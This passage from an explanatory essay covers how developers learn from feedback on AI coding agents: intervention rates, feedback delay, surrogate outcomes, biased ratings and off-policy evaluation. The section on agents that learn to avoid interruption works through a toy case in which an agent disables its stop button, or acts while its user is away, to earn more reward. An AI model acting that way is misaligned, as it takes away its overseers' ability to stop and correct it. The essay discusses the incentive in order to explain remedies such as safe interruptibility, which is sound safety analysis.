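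Changes in the intervention rate can be more informative within a stable group. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff using it and their tasks may still have changed.

Finally, an interruption prevents anyone from seeing how the run would have ended. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) treats an intervention as worthwhile only if it improves the chance of completing the task:

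gain = P(success | intervene) − P(success | let the agent continue)

The log records what happened after the human interrupted, but not what would have happened if the agent had continued. In the invoice example, the agent might have run the tests at step 15, seen the tax report fail and restored the rounding function. For coding tasks, a developer could sometimes find out by copying the workspace at the moment of the interruption and letting the agent finish in the isolated copy.

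### Agents that learn to avoid interruption

Penalizing interruptions gives an agent a reason to prevent them, either by working better or by making itself harder to stop. It can have this incentive even without an explicit penalty. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if someone stops it, and people stop half of its normal runs. It can disable the stop button, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it disables it. Adding a penalty of 1 for each interruption lowers the expected reward for leaving the button alone to 0. An office agent could similarly avoid interruptions by taking steps the user might object to while the user is at lunch.

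Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution in 2016, which MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) summarises. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change the policy it eventually learns. It should learn to do what would be best if nobody were going to interrupt.

They proved that some existing algorithms already have this property. One is Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. After each step it updates the estimate:

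Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s′* is the next state, α sets the size of the update and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all the actions *a′* available in the next state, regardless of which one the agent takes. If a person forces the agent to stop there, the update still uses the value of the best action, so the interruption doesn't lower the value of the actions that led to it. In the example, leaving the button alone keeps its value of 1 and disabling it is worth 0.9. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually took, including a forced stop, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change makes it safe too.

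The proof assumes that an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's action and adds no reward or penalty. The agent must also keep exploring and go uninterrupted often enough to learn where its actions lead. The result does not cover policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, because they learn from the rewards of the runs that actually took place.

A developer using GRPO could leave interrupted runs out of the comparison. In the example, the remaining normal runs would score 1 and runs where the agent disabled the button would score 0.9, so the agent would learn to leave the button alone. But if people mostly stop runs that are going badly, leaving those runs out also removes the failures the agent most needs to learn from. Training on the programmer's correction as a demonstration keeps that information without directly rewarding the agent for going uninterrupted.

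## Delay between the work and the feedback

A programmer who interrupts an agent gives feedback during the run, but most other outcome signals arrive after it ends, sometimes months later. Running more jobs at once raises throughput, the number of signals that arrive per day, but doesn't reduce this feedback latency. If a thousand firms each give an agent a bug to fix today, and faults in the fixes take three weeks to surface, the agent's developer still has to wait three weeks for the thousand outcomes.

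### Where the time goes

Before a developer can act on an outcome, the agent has to do the work, someone has to look at it, its consequences have to appear, and the developer has to retrain the model. For the invoice fix that broke credit notes, the times might be:

| Part of the delay | Time |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the fix | 10 minutes |
| A reviewer looks at it | 1 day |
| A customer finds the fault and a developer reverts the fix | 20 more days |
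| The agent's developer retrains, tests and deploys the model | 5 hours |

The longest part accounts for most of the total delay, so cutting the time in the last row from five hours to one would shorten the total by less than 1%. Accepted edits give feedback quickly because they skip the wait in the third row.

Testing can be slow too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring the length of tasks a new model can handle typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs should take only about a day. Restarting broken runs and checking for cheating, among other things, take up the rest of the time. A developer who waited for such an evaluation before every release could release at most one version a week.

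### Learning cycles in a year

If a developer deploys a model, waits for the outcomes, and retrains before deploying the next version, the total delay limits how many times a year the developer can learn from one change before making another.

| Signal | Total delay | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reactions to Composer | 5 hours | 8,760 / 5 ≈ 1,750 |
| Reverts | 3 weeks | 52 / 3 ≈ 17 |
| Contract renewals | 1 year | 1 |

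A developer with three-week cycles can collect about 100 times as much data per cycle as one with five-hour cycles, and so can measure the effect of each change more precisely. But the data come from the current version, and the bigger the update, the less the next version behaves like it. More data per cycle therefore can't fully replace more cycles.

The developer can also overlap the cycles by releasing a new version every day, trained on the outcomes that arrived that day. With a three-week delay, this gives 365 updates a year instead of 17, but each update uses feedback on a version that is 21 releases old.

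Delayed feedback can make the model overshoot. Suppose an agent asks a clarifying question in 5% of jobs, and 10% would be ideal. Each daily update raises the rate by one percentage point as long as the feedback shows too few questions. The agent reaches 10% on day 5, but the outcomes from that version don't arrive until day 26, when the agent is asking questions in 31% of jobs. Updates a tenth of the size would overshoot by about 2 points instead of 21, but the agent would take 50 days to reach 10%. Reweighting the old data can correct for some of the difference between versions. Jackson and colleagues avoid most of the problem by keeping Composer's cycle short.

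### What delay costs in theory

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much a learner loses when it has to keep making choices while it waits for results. They measured the loss as *regret*, the total reward that the best single choice would have earned if made every time, minus the learner's total. How much regret delay adds depends heavily on whether the process that generates the rewards stays the same over time.

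In the stochastic case, the outcomes of each choice vary by chance around a fixed average. Here delay adds a limited amount to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ · Gᵢ

Δᵢ is how much worse choice *i* is than the best one on average, and Gᵢ is the largest number of results for that choice that the learner is ever waiting for at once. All these quantities are expected values. The proof works because results for the same choice are interchangeable, so the learner can keep a queue of results for each choice and take the next one when needed. If the queue is empty, the learner repeats the choice until a result arrives. The extra loss comes only from repeating poor choices during these waits.

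In the adversarial case, outcomes can follow any pattern, including one that changes just as the learner catches up. (There doesn't have to be an actual opponent.) The bound now grows by multiplication. If *f*(n) is the bound on regret after *n* choices without delay, then with delay it becomes:

(G + 1) · f(n / (G + 1))

One way to handle delayed feedback is to run many copies of the learner side by side. Each copy makes one choice, then waits for the result before making another. No copy has to choose while its last result is still pending, but each learns from only a fraction of the results.

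Suppose a vendor handles 1,000 jobs a day, chooses one of two agents for each, and learns each outcome after three weeks. It is always waiting for about 21,000 outcomes. If one agent succeeds 2 percentage points less often than the other, then in the stochastic case the delay causes at most 0.02 × 21,000 = 420 extra failures, which is hardly noticeable over a year of 365,000 jobs. In the adversarial case, the vendor would need 21,001 copies of the learner, and each would make about 17 choices a year, one per three-week cycle. With a typical bound of f(n) = √n, the guaranteed limit on the average loss rises from 0.0017 successes per job to 0.24, which is too high to guarantee much.

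Real deployments fall between these cases, because users, codebases and the agent's competitors all change, but usually gradually. The stochastic result is probably the better guide for delays of a few hours or days, but it would be too optimistic for a delay of a year, because so much changes in that time.

Both results also assume that the delay is independent of things that often affect it in practice. The adversarial result assumes that it doesn't depend on what the learner chose, while the stochastic result allows that but assumes that it doesn't depend on how well the choice turned out. Feedback on code violates the second assumption, because merges take about a day and reverts take weeks. An agent's newest work therefore looks better than it is, and a developer who trains on it immediately will count faulty changes as successes.

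The stochastic result also covers only a finite list of choices, whereas a language model can write almost anything. These results are upper limits on the loss. Joulani and colleagues note that proofs that no algorithm could do better exist only for cases where the learner also sees what its other choices would have earned. That information isn't available for an agent's live work.

### Early substitutes for late outcomes

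A vendor can try to predict renewals from what customers do in the first month instead of waiting a year to see them. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of how companies make such predictions, describes a simple method that practitioners call an "autosurrogate". They take the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiply it by a conversion factor, and use the result to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. The short run is usually about seven days or the length of a typical experiment.

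The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a more careful method, the *surrogate index*. It uses past data to predict the late outcome Y from several early measures S and the customer's characteristics X:

index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The vendor then runs an experiment, calculates the index for each customer, and compares the averages for the old and new agents.

For example, suppose that past customers who kept at least 70% of the agent's code in their first month renewed 90% of the time, and other customers renewed 60% of the time. In a randomised test, half the customers with the old agent reach the 70% mark, compared with 80% of those with the new one. The predicted renewal rates are:

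old agent: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 75%

new agent: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 84%

The vendor has an estimate of +9 percentage points after one month instead of twelve.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. No hidden factor may affect both which agent a customer gets and the outcomes, and random assignment ensures this. The link between early measures and renewal must also be the same in the experiment as in the past data. The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that the early measures capture the agent's whole effect on renewal, so that once we know them and the customer's characteristics, knowing which agent the customer had doesn't help predict renewal.

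An agent can easily violate this. Imagine that the new agent copies the currency conversion into every file that needs it, where the old agent would have written one shared function. The code works, so programmers keep it. In the eighth month the firm changes its exchange-rate provider, and its developers have to find and repair forty copies. If this lowers the renewal rate among customers who kept most of the code from 90% to 75%, the new agent's true renewal rate is:

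0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 72%

The new agent has lowered renewals by 3 points, although the index predicted a 9-point rise. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox, where a change improves the early measure but worsens the outcome that measure was supposed to predict.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that adding more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Here, a measure of duplicated code would have helped if someone had thought to include it and past customers' code had varied enough in duplication to show its effect. But the index can be wrong even when the whole effect passes through the early measures. For example, firms that are keen on AI may both keep more code and renew more often. Getting other firms to keep more code would then raise renewals by less than the index predicts.

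The surrogate index can work well in a stable business. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examined discounts offered to newspaper subscribers, using 18 months of payment data. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the newspaper's existing practice, presumably because a discount lowers revenue at first even if it keeps a subscriber. An agent vendor has a harder problem because its past data come from older agents that may have had different faults.

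### How much delay the work itself adds

Longer tasks add to the delay even when people react at once. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest estimates of the length of tasks that models complete half the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

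These are hours of skilled human work, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If they are five times faster, a 27-hour task takes an agent 5.4 hours and a one-hour task takes 12 minutes. If the trend continued for another year, tasks would become about ten times longer, and the agent would need around 54 hours. The table shows how many cycles would fit in a year if everything other than the work took five hours or three weeks.

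| Agent's working time | Other delays of 5 hours | Other delays of 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1,685 | 17.4 |
| 5.4 hours | 842 | 17.2 |
| 54 hours | 148 | 15.7 |

On today's longest tasks, a developer with a fast cycle like Composer's would complete half as many training cycles, while a developer that waits to see whether work is reverted would be slowed very little.

The estimate of 27 hours is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the latest figure, this gives a range of roughly 12 to 62 hours of human work, or 2 to 12 hours for the agent. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

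The tasks people give agents at work may also be much shorter than the ones on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the matching model, and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, an agent's working time usually adds minutes rather than hours to the delay. That fits Cursor's experience that most interactions are still fairly short.

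### Whether longer tasks give clearer verdicts

Jackson and colleagues expect that as tasks get longer, feedback will be "less frequent but also crisper". They give no data to show that it will be crisper, but the claim is plausible. A programmer may be unable to tell whether one edit to the invoice code is right, because that depends on edits the agent hasn't made yet. Once the job is finished, the programmer can create an invoice in two currencies and check the total.

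One objection to training on feedback that arrives at the end of a long job is that a single verdict has to cover every decision in it. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes a hypothetical agent that works with someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. It proposes using the thumbs up mainly to decide whether to train the model on what it learned that week. This is a much less demanding use of the verdict than working out which of the week's decisions were good.

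We can estimate the trade-off by counting information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If a verdict is correct with probability *a*, it carries:

1 + a · log₂ a + (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) bits

A yes-or-no verdict that is right 70% of the time carries 0.12 bits of information, and one that is right 95% of the time carries 0.71, about six times as much. But if one of the more accurate verdicts replaces reactions to twenty separate edits, each right 70% of the time, the developer gets 0.71 bits instead of 2.4, and would get only one bit even if the verdict were always right.

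This calculation overstates the value of the twenty reactions because it assumes that their errors are independent. If the programmer accepts every edit that looks tidy, all twenty reactions may be wrong for the same reason, and collecting more won't help. The reactions also can't show that twenty reasonable edits fail to work together. The single verdict has an advantage on jobs like that.

How much a job's final verdict reveals about any one decision depends on how the decisions combine. Suppose a single wrong step ruins the job, and the agent succeeds half the time. Getting a particular step right then raises the chance of success from zero to about 50%, whether the job has 20 steps or 200. But when the job fails, ten times as many steps could be the cause in the longer one. If each step instead contributes a little to the quality of a report, its influence on the verdict shrinks as the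 report gets longer, just as one job has little effect on whether a customer renews.

Existing verdicts on finished work are not very reliable. The maintainers METR recruited turned down about a third of human patches that their projects had already merged. In the earlier illustration based on Qi and colleagues' performance fixes, the decision to merge or reject a fix agreed with whether it worked in only about 66% of cases, no better than the 70% assumed here for a single edit. The person who asked for the work and then uses it may judge it better than a maintainer reading a stranger's patch. But someone with ten minutes to check five hours of an agent's work will probably test the main result and skim the rest.

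The first half of the prediction seems right, since people who leave an agent to work in the background also stop interrupting and correcting it. Users are likely to give clearer verdicts only when they can try out the result, as with the invoice. Even then, a developer would benefit from continuing to collect any smaller signals the job produces.

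## Missing and selective feedback

Many runs never get a verdict, not even a late one such as a revert, because the user closes the window, nobody reviews the change, or the customer doesn't let the vendor see its data. How much the missing verdicts mislead a developer depends more on why they are missing than on how many there are.

### Three reasons for a missing verdict

A verdict is *missing completely at random* if its absence has nothing to do with the run. If a faulty server loses one rating in ten at random, the developer has fewer ratings, but their average differs from the full average only by chance.

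Statisticians use the confusing name *missing at random* for cases where the chance that a verdict is missing depends only on recorded facts. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a firm's payment code, of which 60% are good, and 900 changes to internal tools, of which 90% are good. The firm reviews every payment change but only one in ten of the others, chosen at random. If the reviewers judge correctly, they approve about 60 + 81 = 141 of 190 changes, or 74%, although 87% of all changes are good. The developer knows which code each change touched, so it can correct the estimate by counting each internal-tool review ten times, which gives about (60 + 810) / 1,000 = 87%.

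A verdict is *missing not at random* if whether it is missing depends on the outcome itself, even among runs that look the same in the records. For example, a user whose invoice comes out wrong may be more likely to leave a rating than one whose invoice is right. The developer can't detect this from the ratings alone, because it doesn't know how the unrated runs turned out.

Real data can mix the last two problems. Anthropic found that, in sessions that produced code, managers had verified successes slightly more often than software engineers, and it suggests that managers may be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for. Recording each user's occupation would help only if the developer also knew how much more readily managers confirm a success.

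### How 44 ratings can mislead

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 700 are good. Satisfied users leave a rating 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time.

| Runs | Number | Chance of a rating | Ratings | Weight per rating | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 700 | 2% | 14 thumbs up | 50 | 700 |
| Bad | 300 | 10% | 30 thumbs down | 10 | 300 |

Only 14 of the 44 ratings are positive, or 32%. If the developer knows the response rates, it can correct this with inverse-probability weighting, which divides each rating by the probability of receiving it. A thumbs up stands for 1 / 0.02 = 50 good runs and a thumbs down for 1 / 0.10 = 10 bad ones. With yᵢ = 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and pᵢ for the chance of a rating, the estimate is:

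share good = Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ) = 700 / (700 + 300) = 70%

The large weights also magnify chance. If 10 satisfied users had left ratings instead of 14, the estimate would have been 62.5%.

The bigger problem is that the developer rarely knows the response rates. To calculate that satisfied users rate 2% of the time, the developer would need to know how many users were satisfied, which is what it is trying to find out. All of the following combinations produce 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down from 1,000 runs.

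| Share of good runs | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 70% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 30% |

There are two observed numbers and three unknowns, so collecting a thousand times as many ratings wouldn't reveal which row is true.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured this error on 10,232 answers that GPT-4 had already graded, 62.5% of them as good. They grouped the answers by topic and simulated users who rated some topics more often than others. When users' likelihood of responding depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The raw ratings were now 26% positive, and the same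 weighting raised the estimate only to 38%.

### Who uses the agent and for what

Selection begins before there is any run to rate. METR (2026) encountered this in an experiment on how much AI tools speed up programmers. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

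In METR's raw estimates, AI cut working time by 18% for developers returning from an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real effect was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were the ones that stood to gain most from AI. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away. Random assignment made the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submitted and finished, but the comparison didn't cover the rest.

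An agent's users also change after its release. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, while its longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that the new users' sessions were different, and that people returning from holiday moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Someone who judged the agent's abilities by the length of these turns might have concluded that it was getting worse.

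A change in who uses an agent can hide a real improvement. In Anthropic's data, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users with at least intermediate expertise did so in 28% to 33%. Suppose a new agent raises the rate from 15% to 18% for novices and from 30% to 33% for everyone else. If novices' share of sessions also grows from 10% to 40% because the new agent attracts more of them, the overall rate falls from 28.5% to 27%.

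Existing users add to the problem by giving an agent harder work as it improves. Anthropic (2025) interviewed its own engineers, many of whom had started with simple tasks and handed over more complex ones as they came to trust Claude. Over six months, work on new features grew from 14% to 37% of their Claude Code use, and design and planning from 1% to 10%. Among users in general, the estimated value of an average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, based on what similar work would cost on a freelance marketplace.

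The next table shows an invented example in which the new agent is better at everything.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 95% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Overall success | 84% | 72.5% |

The new agent would have succeeded 90.5% of the time on the old mix of tasks. A developer who records difficulty can make this comparison, but it assumes that "hard" describes the same kind of task for both agents. If users also bring the new agent harder tasks within that category, it will still look worse than it is.

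*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations. A language model rated each user's fluency, meaning how skilfully they used the AI, and the complexity of their task, both from 1 to 5. The most fluent users brought tasks with an average complexity of 3.1, and 64% of their conversations showed some sign of failure. For the least fluent users, the figures were 1.5 and 24%. After adjusting for complexity, conversation length and subject, greater fluency was associated with more success. However, the fluency rating was partly based on whether users questioned and refined the AI's answers, which they have more reason to do when an answer is bad. This may explain some of the link between fluency and failure.

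### Unfinished, unreviewed and private runs

Runs that users abandon may leave no record. SWE-chat, for example, lacks coding sessions in which the developer threw away all the agent's work. To check how much this could matter, Baumann and colleagues assumed that a share *a* of all sessions had ended that way and scored zero, which multiplies the observed average of 73.2 out of 100 by 1 − *a*.

| Abandoned share of all sessions | Average success score |
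|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A score of zero is the most pessimistic assumption, since a user may learn something from an attempt they discard.

Abandonment can also make a better agent look worse. Suppose users abandon 20 of every 100 sessions, and the logs omit those sessions. With a better agent, users finish 10 of the 20, but the agent scores only 40 on them. If abandoned sessions count as zero, the true average rises from 58.6 to 62.6, while the average in the logs falls from 73.2 to 69.5 because it now includes the 10 low-scoring sessions.

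Many of the runs that do finish get no reaction, even when they fail. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the failure was invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, which left little opportunity to object. But even in longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Newer models failed much less often on a sample of the same prompts, but most of their failures were still invisible. That test used only single messages, so it can't show whether people now complain more readily during long jobs.

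A vendor may be able to train only on data from customers who agree to it, just as SWE-chat covers only developers who opted in. If every bank refuses, the chance of getting feedback from a bank is zero, and inverse-probability weighting, which divides by that chance, can't correct for the missing data. The vendor must either assume that what it learns from other customers also applies to banks or persuade a few banks to share some results.

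### Asking users and auditing silent runs

A developer can choose runs at random and ask their users for a rating. This removes the bias from who volunteers, but some people will ignore the question. Suppose the developer asks about 200 runs, of which 140 (70%) are good, and gets replies from 30% of satisfied users and 50% of dissatisfied ones. It receives 42 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, or 58% positive. That is much closer to 70% than the original 32%, but the estimate would be accurate only if satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to reply.

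Auditing silent runs avoids the need for a reply. In the ratings example, 956 runs have no rating, and 686 of these, or 72%, are good. The developer draws 100 of them at random and has an expert judge each one. If the expert approves 72, the estimate for all 1,000 runs is:

(14 + 0.72 × 956) / 1,000 ≈ 70%

The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Nearly all of this information comes from the audit rather than the 44 volunteered ratings.

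An audit depends on the developer having a record of the silent runs and on the expert being able to tell good work from bad. Some sessions may never have been logged, and even experts may misjudge the work. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. An auditor who rejected a third of the good runs and all of the bad ones would lower the estimate to about 47%. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking any statistical correction against a small set of human-judged cases, but that check also depends on how well the judges can tell good work from bad.

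### Bounds and models of who responds

Without an audit, a developer can report a range for the share of good runs. If the ratings are correct, at least 14 of the 1,000 runs were good and at least 30 were bad, so the share is between 1.4% and 97%. This range requires no assumption about the silent users, but it is too wide to be of much use.

An assumption about response rates narrows it. If dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, then:

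share good = 14k / (14k + 30)

A developer who is confident that *k* lies between 1 and 10 can conclude that between 32% and 82% of the runs were good. If the ranges for two agents largely overlap, the agents may still differ in quality, but the developer can't use the ratings to choose between them.

A model of the response process also estimates which values of *k* are likely. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, and let both numbers vary by topic. In the simulation where 26% of the raw ratings were positive but 62.5% of the answers were good, their model estimated that 55% were good, with a 95% interval of 38% to 72%.

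The test favoured the model, because the simulated satisfied users also responded 7% of the time on average. When the researchers removed the link between dissatisfaction and response, the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there and was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw ratings.

For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting *k* to the number of thumbs down divided by the number of thumbs up. In the ratings example this is 30 / 14, and the formula then gives exactly 50%. It would give 50% for any agent, because this choice of *k* assumes that half the runs are good. They use this value only as the centre of a wide range, but if a developer has few ratings, the estimate would still mostly reflect that assumption.

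### Silence as an unknown label

How developers treat missing feedback also affects what a reward model learns. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies get a love reaction, and Han and colleagues labelled all the others 0. That makes sense for predicting reactions, but the resulting model sometimes penalized correct refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat silent cases as unlabelled instead of negative. Their main example is a user who copies an answer. Copying suggests that the answer was good, but people also leave good answers uncopied. If an answer is good with probability *q* and users copy good answers with probability *t*, the chance that an uncopied answer is good is:

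P(good | not copied) = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

Suppose 70% of answers to factual questions are good, and so are 70% of replies in casual chat. If users copy 80% of the good factual answers, an uncopied answer has a 32% chance of being good. If they copy only 5% of the good chat replies, an uncopied reply has a 69% chance. Simpler methods for unlabelled data typically assume that this chance is the same everywhere.

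Wang and colleagues train one model to predict *q* and another to predict *t* for each prompt and answer. Each silent case then counts as partly good and partly bad, in proportion to the current estimates. They tested this by simulating users' behaviour from three datasets with known ratings. On one dataset, a reward model that counted silence as negative explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while their method explained 52% and the best alternative 48%. The pattern was similar on the other two, so most of the gain came from no longer treating every silent case as a failure.

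The method assumes that users copy only good answers, and the proof that it is unbiased also requires the estimated probabilities to be correct. The logs record only how often users copy answers, which is the share of answers that are good multiplied by the share of good answers that users copy. If users copy 14% of the answers to some kind of question, it could be that 70% of the answers are good and users copy 20% of the good ones, or that 20% are good and users copy 70% of them. A developer could distinguish these cases by auditing a random sample of the uncopied answers, of which about 65% would be good in the first case and 7% in the second.

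## Confounding and learning from logged runs

Even if every run received a verdict, each would show the result of only one course of action. If an agent tries to fix the invoice bug by rewriting the rounding function and a reviewer rejects the change, the log can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a version that converted the amounts first. That missing result is a *counterfactual* outcome, which a developer can only estimate from other runs.

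*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses Y(a) for the outcome a job would have if the developer set some choice, such as the model, to *a*. The developer wants E[Y(a)], the average outcome if every job got *a*. A log directly provides only E[Y | A = a], the average over the jobs that happened to get *a*. The two averages differ when a confounder influences both the choice and the outcome. For example, if a router sends harder requests to the larger of two models, the larger model will look worse than it is.

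### A worse model with better results

Suppose engineers choose between two models, and senior engineers prefer model B because it is faster.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with senior engineers | 80% | 75% |
| Success with junior engineers | 50% | 45% |
| Share of the model's jobs from senior engineers | 20% | 80% |
| Overall success | 56% | 69% |

Model A is 5 points better for everyone, but model B looks 13 points better in the log. If the vendor has recorded each engineer's seniority, X, it can compare the models on the same mix of people:

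E[Y(a)] = Σₓ P(x) · E[Y | A = a, X = x]

With equal numbers of jobs from senior and junior engineers, this gives 65% for model A and 60% for model B. The correction works only if X includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome. For instance, engineers of equal seniority may differ in how clearly they describe a job.

Developers choose models for reasons that affect the outcome. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 203 developers in which 73% reported matching the model to the difficulty of the task, while 27% usually kept the default. Developers' experience is another confounder. Schulz, in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, describes a study of Cursor users by the economist Suproteem Sarkar. Accept rates for agent edits were about 6% higher, relative to the average, for each standard deviation of experience,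 which RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* gives as 6.6 years. Accept rates for Tab suggestions fell with experience, so having more experienced users could raise one product's accept rate and lower another's.

The type of task can also distort comparisons between agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents, which did different mixes of work. Maintainers merged 82.1% of the documentation changes but only 66.1% of the new features. Codex had a higher merge rate than Devin overall (77.9% against 61.6%) but a lower one on changes to tests (59.6% against 64.7%), although that reversal wasn't statistically significant. Task type doesn't explain the whole gap, since maintainers merged 83.0% of Codex's bug fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. Comparing agents on the same type of task still doesn't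 account for the users' expertise or for the repository's record of merging agents' work, which strongly predicts whether maintainers will merge later pull requests.

### When a log supports causal claims

An agent's choices within a run are easier to study than a user's choice of model. At step 12 of the earlier example, the agent could rewrite the rounding function, convert the amounts or hard-code an exchange rate, and the software picked one at random. The engineer's skill could affect the probability of each option only through what the agent had read, such as the prompt and the files. Among runs with the same context, chance alone determines which action the agent takes, as in a randomised experiment.

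A log supports causal claims about these choices if it meets four conditions:

- The developer keeps everything the model read before each action, including system instructions and tool results.
- The developer knows the probability of each logged action, or still has the old model and can recalculate it.
- The old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. Statisticians call this *overlap*.
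- One run doesn't affect the outcome of another.

Logs often don't meet the first condition. tianpan.co's *Counterfactual Logging* (2026) describes traces that kept the model's full replies but only a one-line summary of what each tool returned. Suppose an agent runs the full test suite mainly when an error message looks serious. If the log omits the message, running the tests will seem to cause failures.

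Random sampling of the agent's actions also doesn't help a developer compare models that users picked for themselves, because the users didn't pick at random. Human interventions cause the same problem. For example, a programmer may stop an agent because a colleague has just mentioned a change in the tax rules. Interrupted runs then differ from the others in ways the log doesn't record, so comparing their success rates can't establish whether interrupting helped. The agent's actions are still random samples from its policy as long as the agent didn't have the unrecorded information either. But if the programmer restarts the agent until it does something they like, and the log keeps only the last attempt, the logged actions are no longer a random sample from the policy.

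Runs affect one another when they share code or reviewers. If half of a firm's jobs go to a new agent that opens twice as many pull requests, reviewers may neglect the other half. The new agent will then look better in the comparison than it would if it handled all the jobs. The vendor can reduce this problem by giving each firm or repository a single agent, but this leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

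### Reweighting logged runs

Suppose the log meets these conditions, and a developer wants to estimate how a new policy, πₑ, would perform using runs from the old one, π_b. A run τ consists of actions a₁ to a_T and the observations o₁ to o_T that the agent receives before them. Let hₜ be everything the agent has seen and done by the time it chooses action aₜ. The probability of a run under policy π is:

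p_π(τ) = Πₜ P(oₜ | earlier events) · π(aₜ | hₜ)

P covers everything outside the agent, including its tools and the people who respond to it. As Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out, this part is the same for both policies and cancels when we divide one probability by the other. Only the agent's own choices remain:

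w(τ) = pₑ(τ) / p_b(τ) = ρ₁ · ρ₂ ⋯ ρ_T, where ρₜ = πₑ(aₜ | hₜ) / π_b(aₜ | hₜ)

If R(τ) is the run's total reward, then:

Eₑ[R] = Σ pₑ(τ) R(τ) = Σ p_b(τ) w(τ) R(τ) = E_b[w R]

The average reward under the new policy therefore equals the weighted average under the old one. *Importance sampling* estimates it by multiplying each logged run's reward by its weight and averaging over all N runs. In this example, the policies differ only at step 12:

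| Action | Old policy | New policy | Weight | Logged runs | Successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the function | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 600 | 240 | 120 |
| Convert the amounts | 10% | 60% | 6 | 100 | 90 | 540 |
| Write in a fixed rate | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 300 | 30 | 10 |

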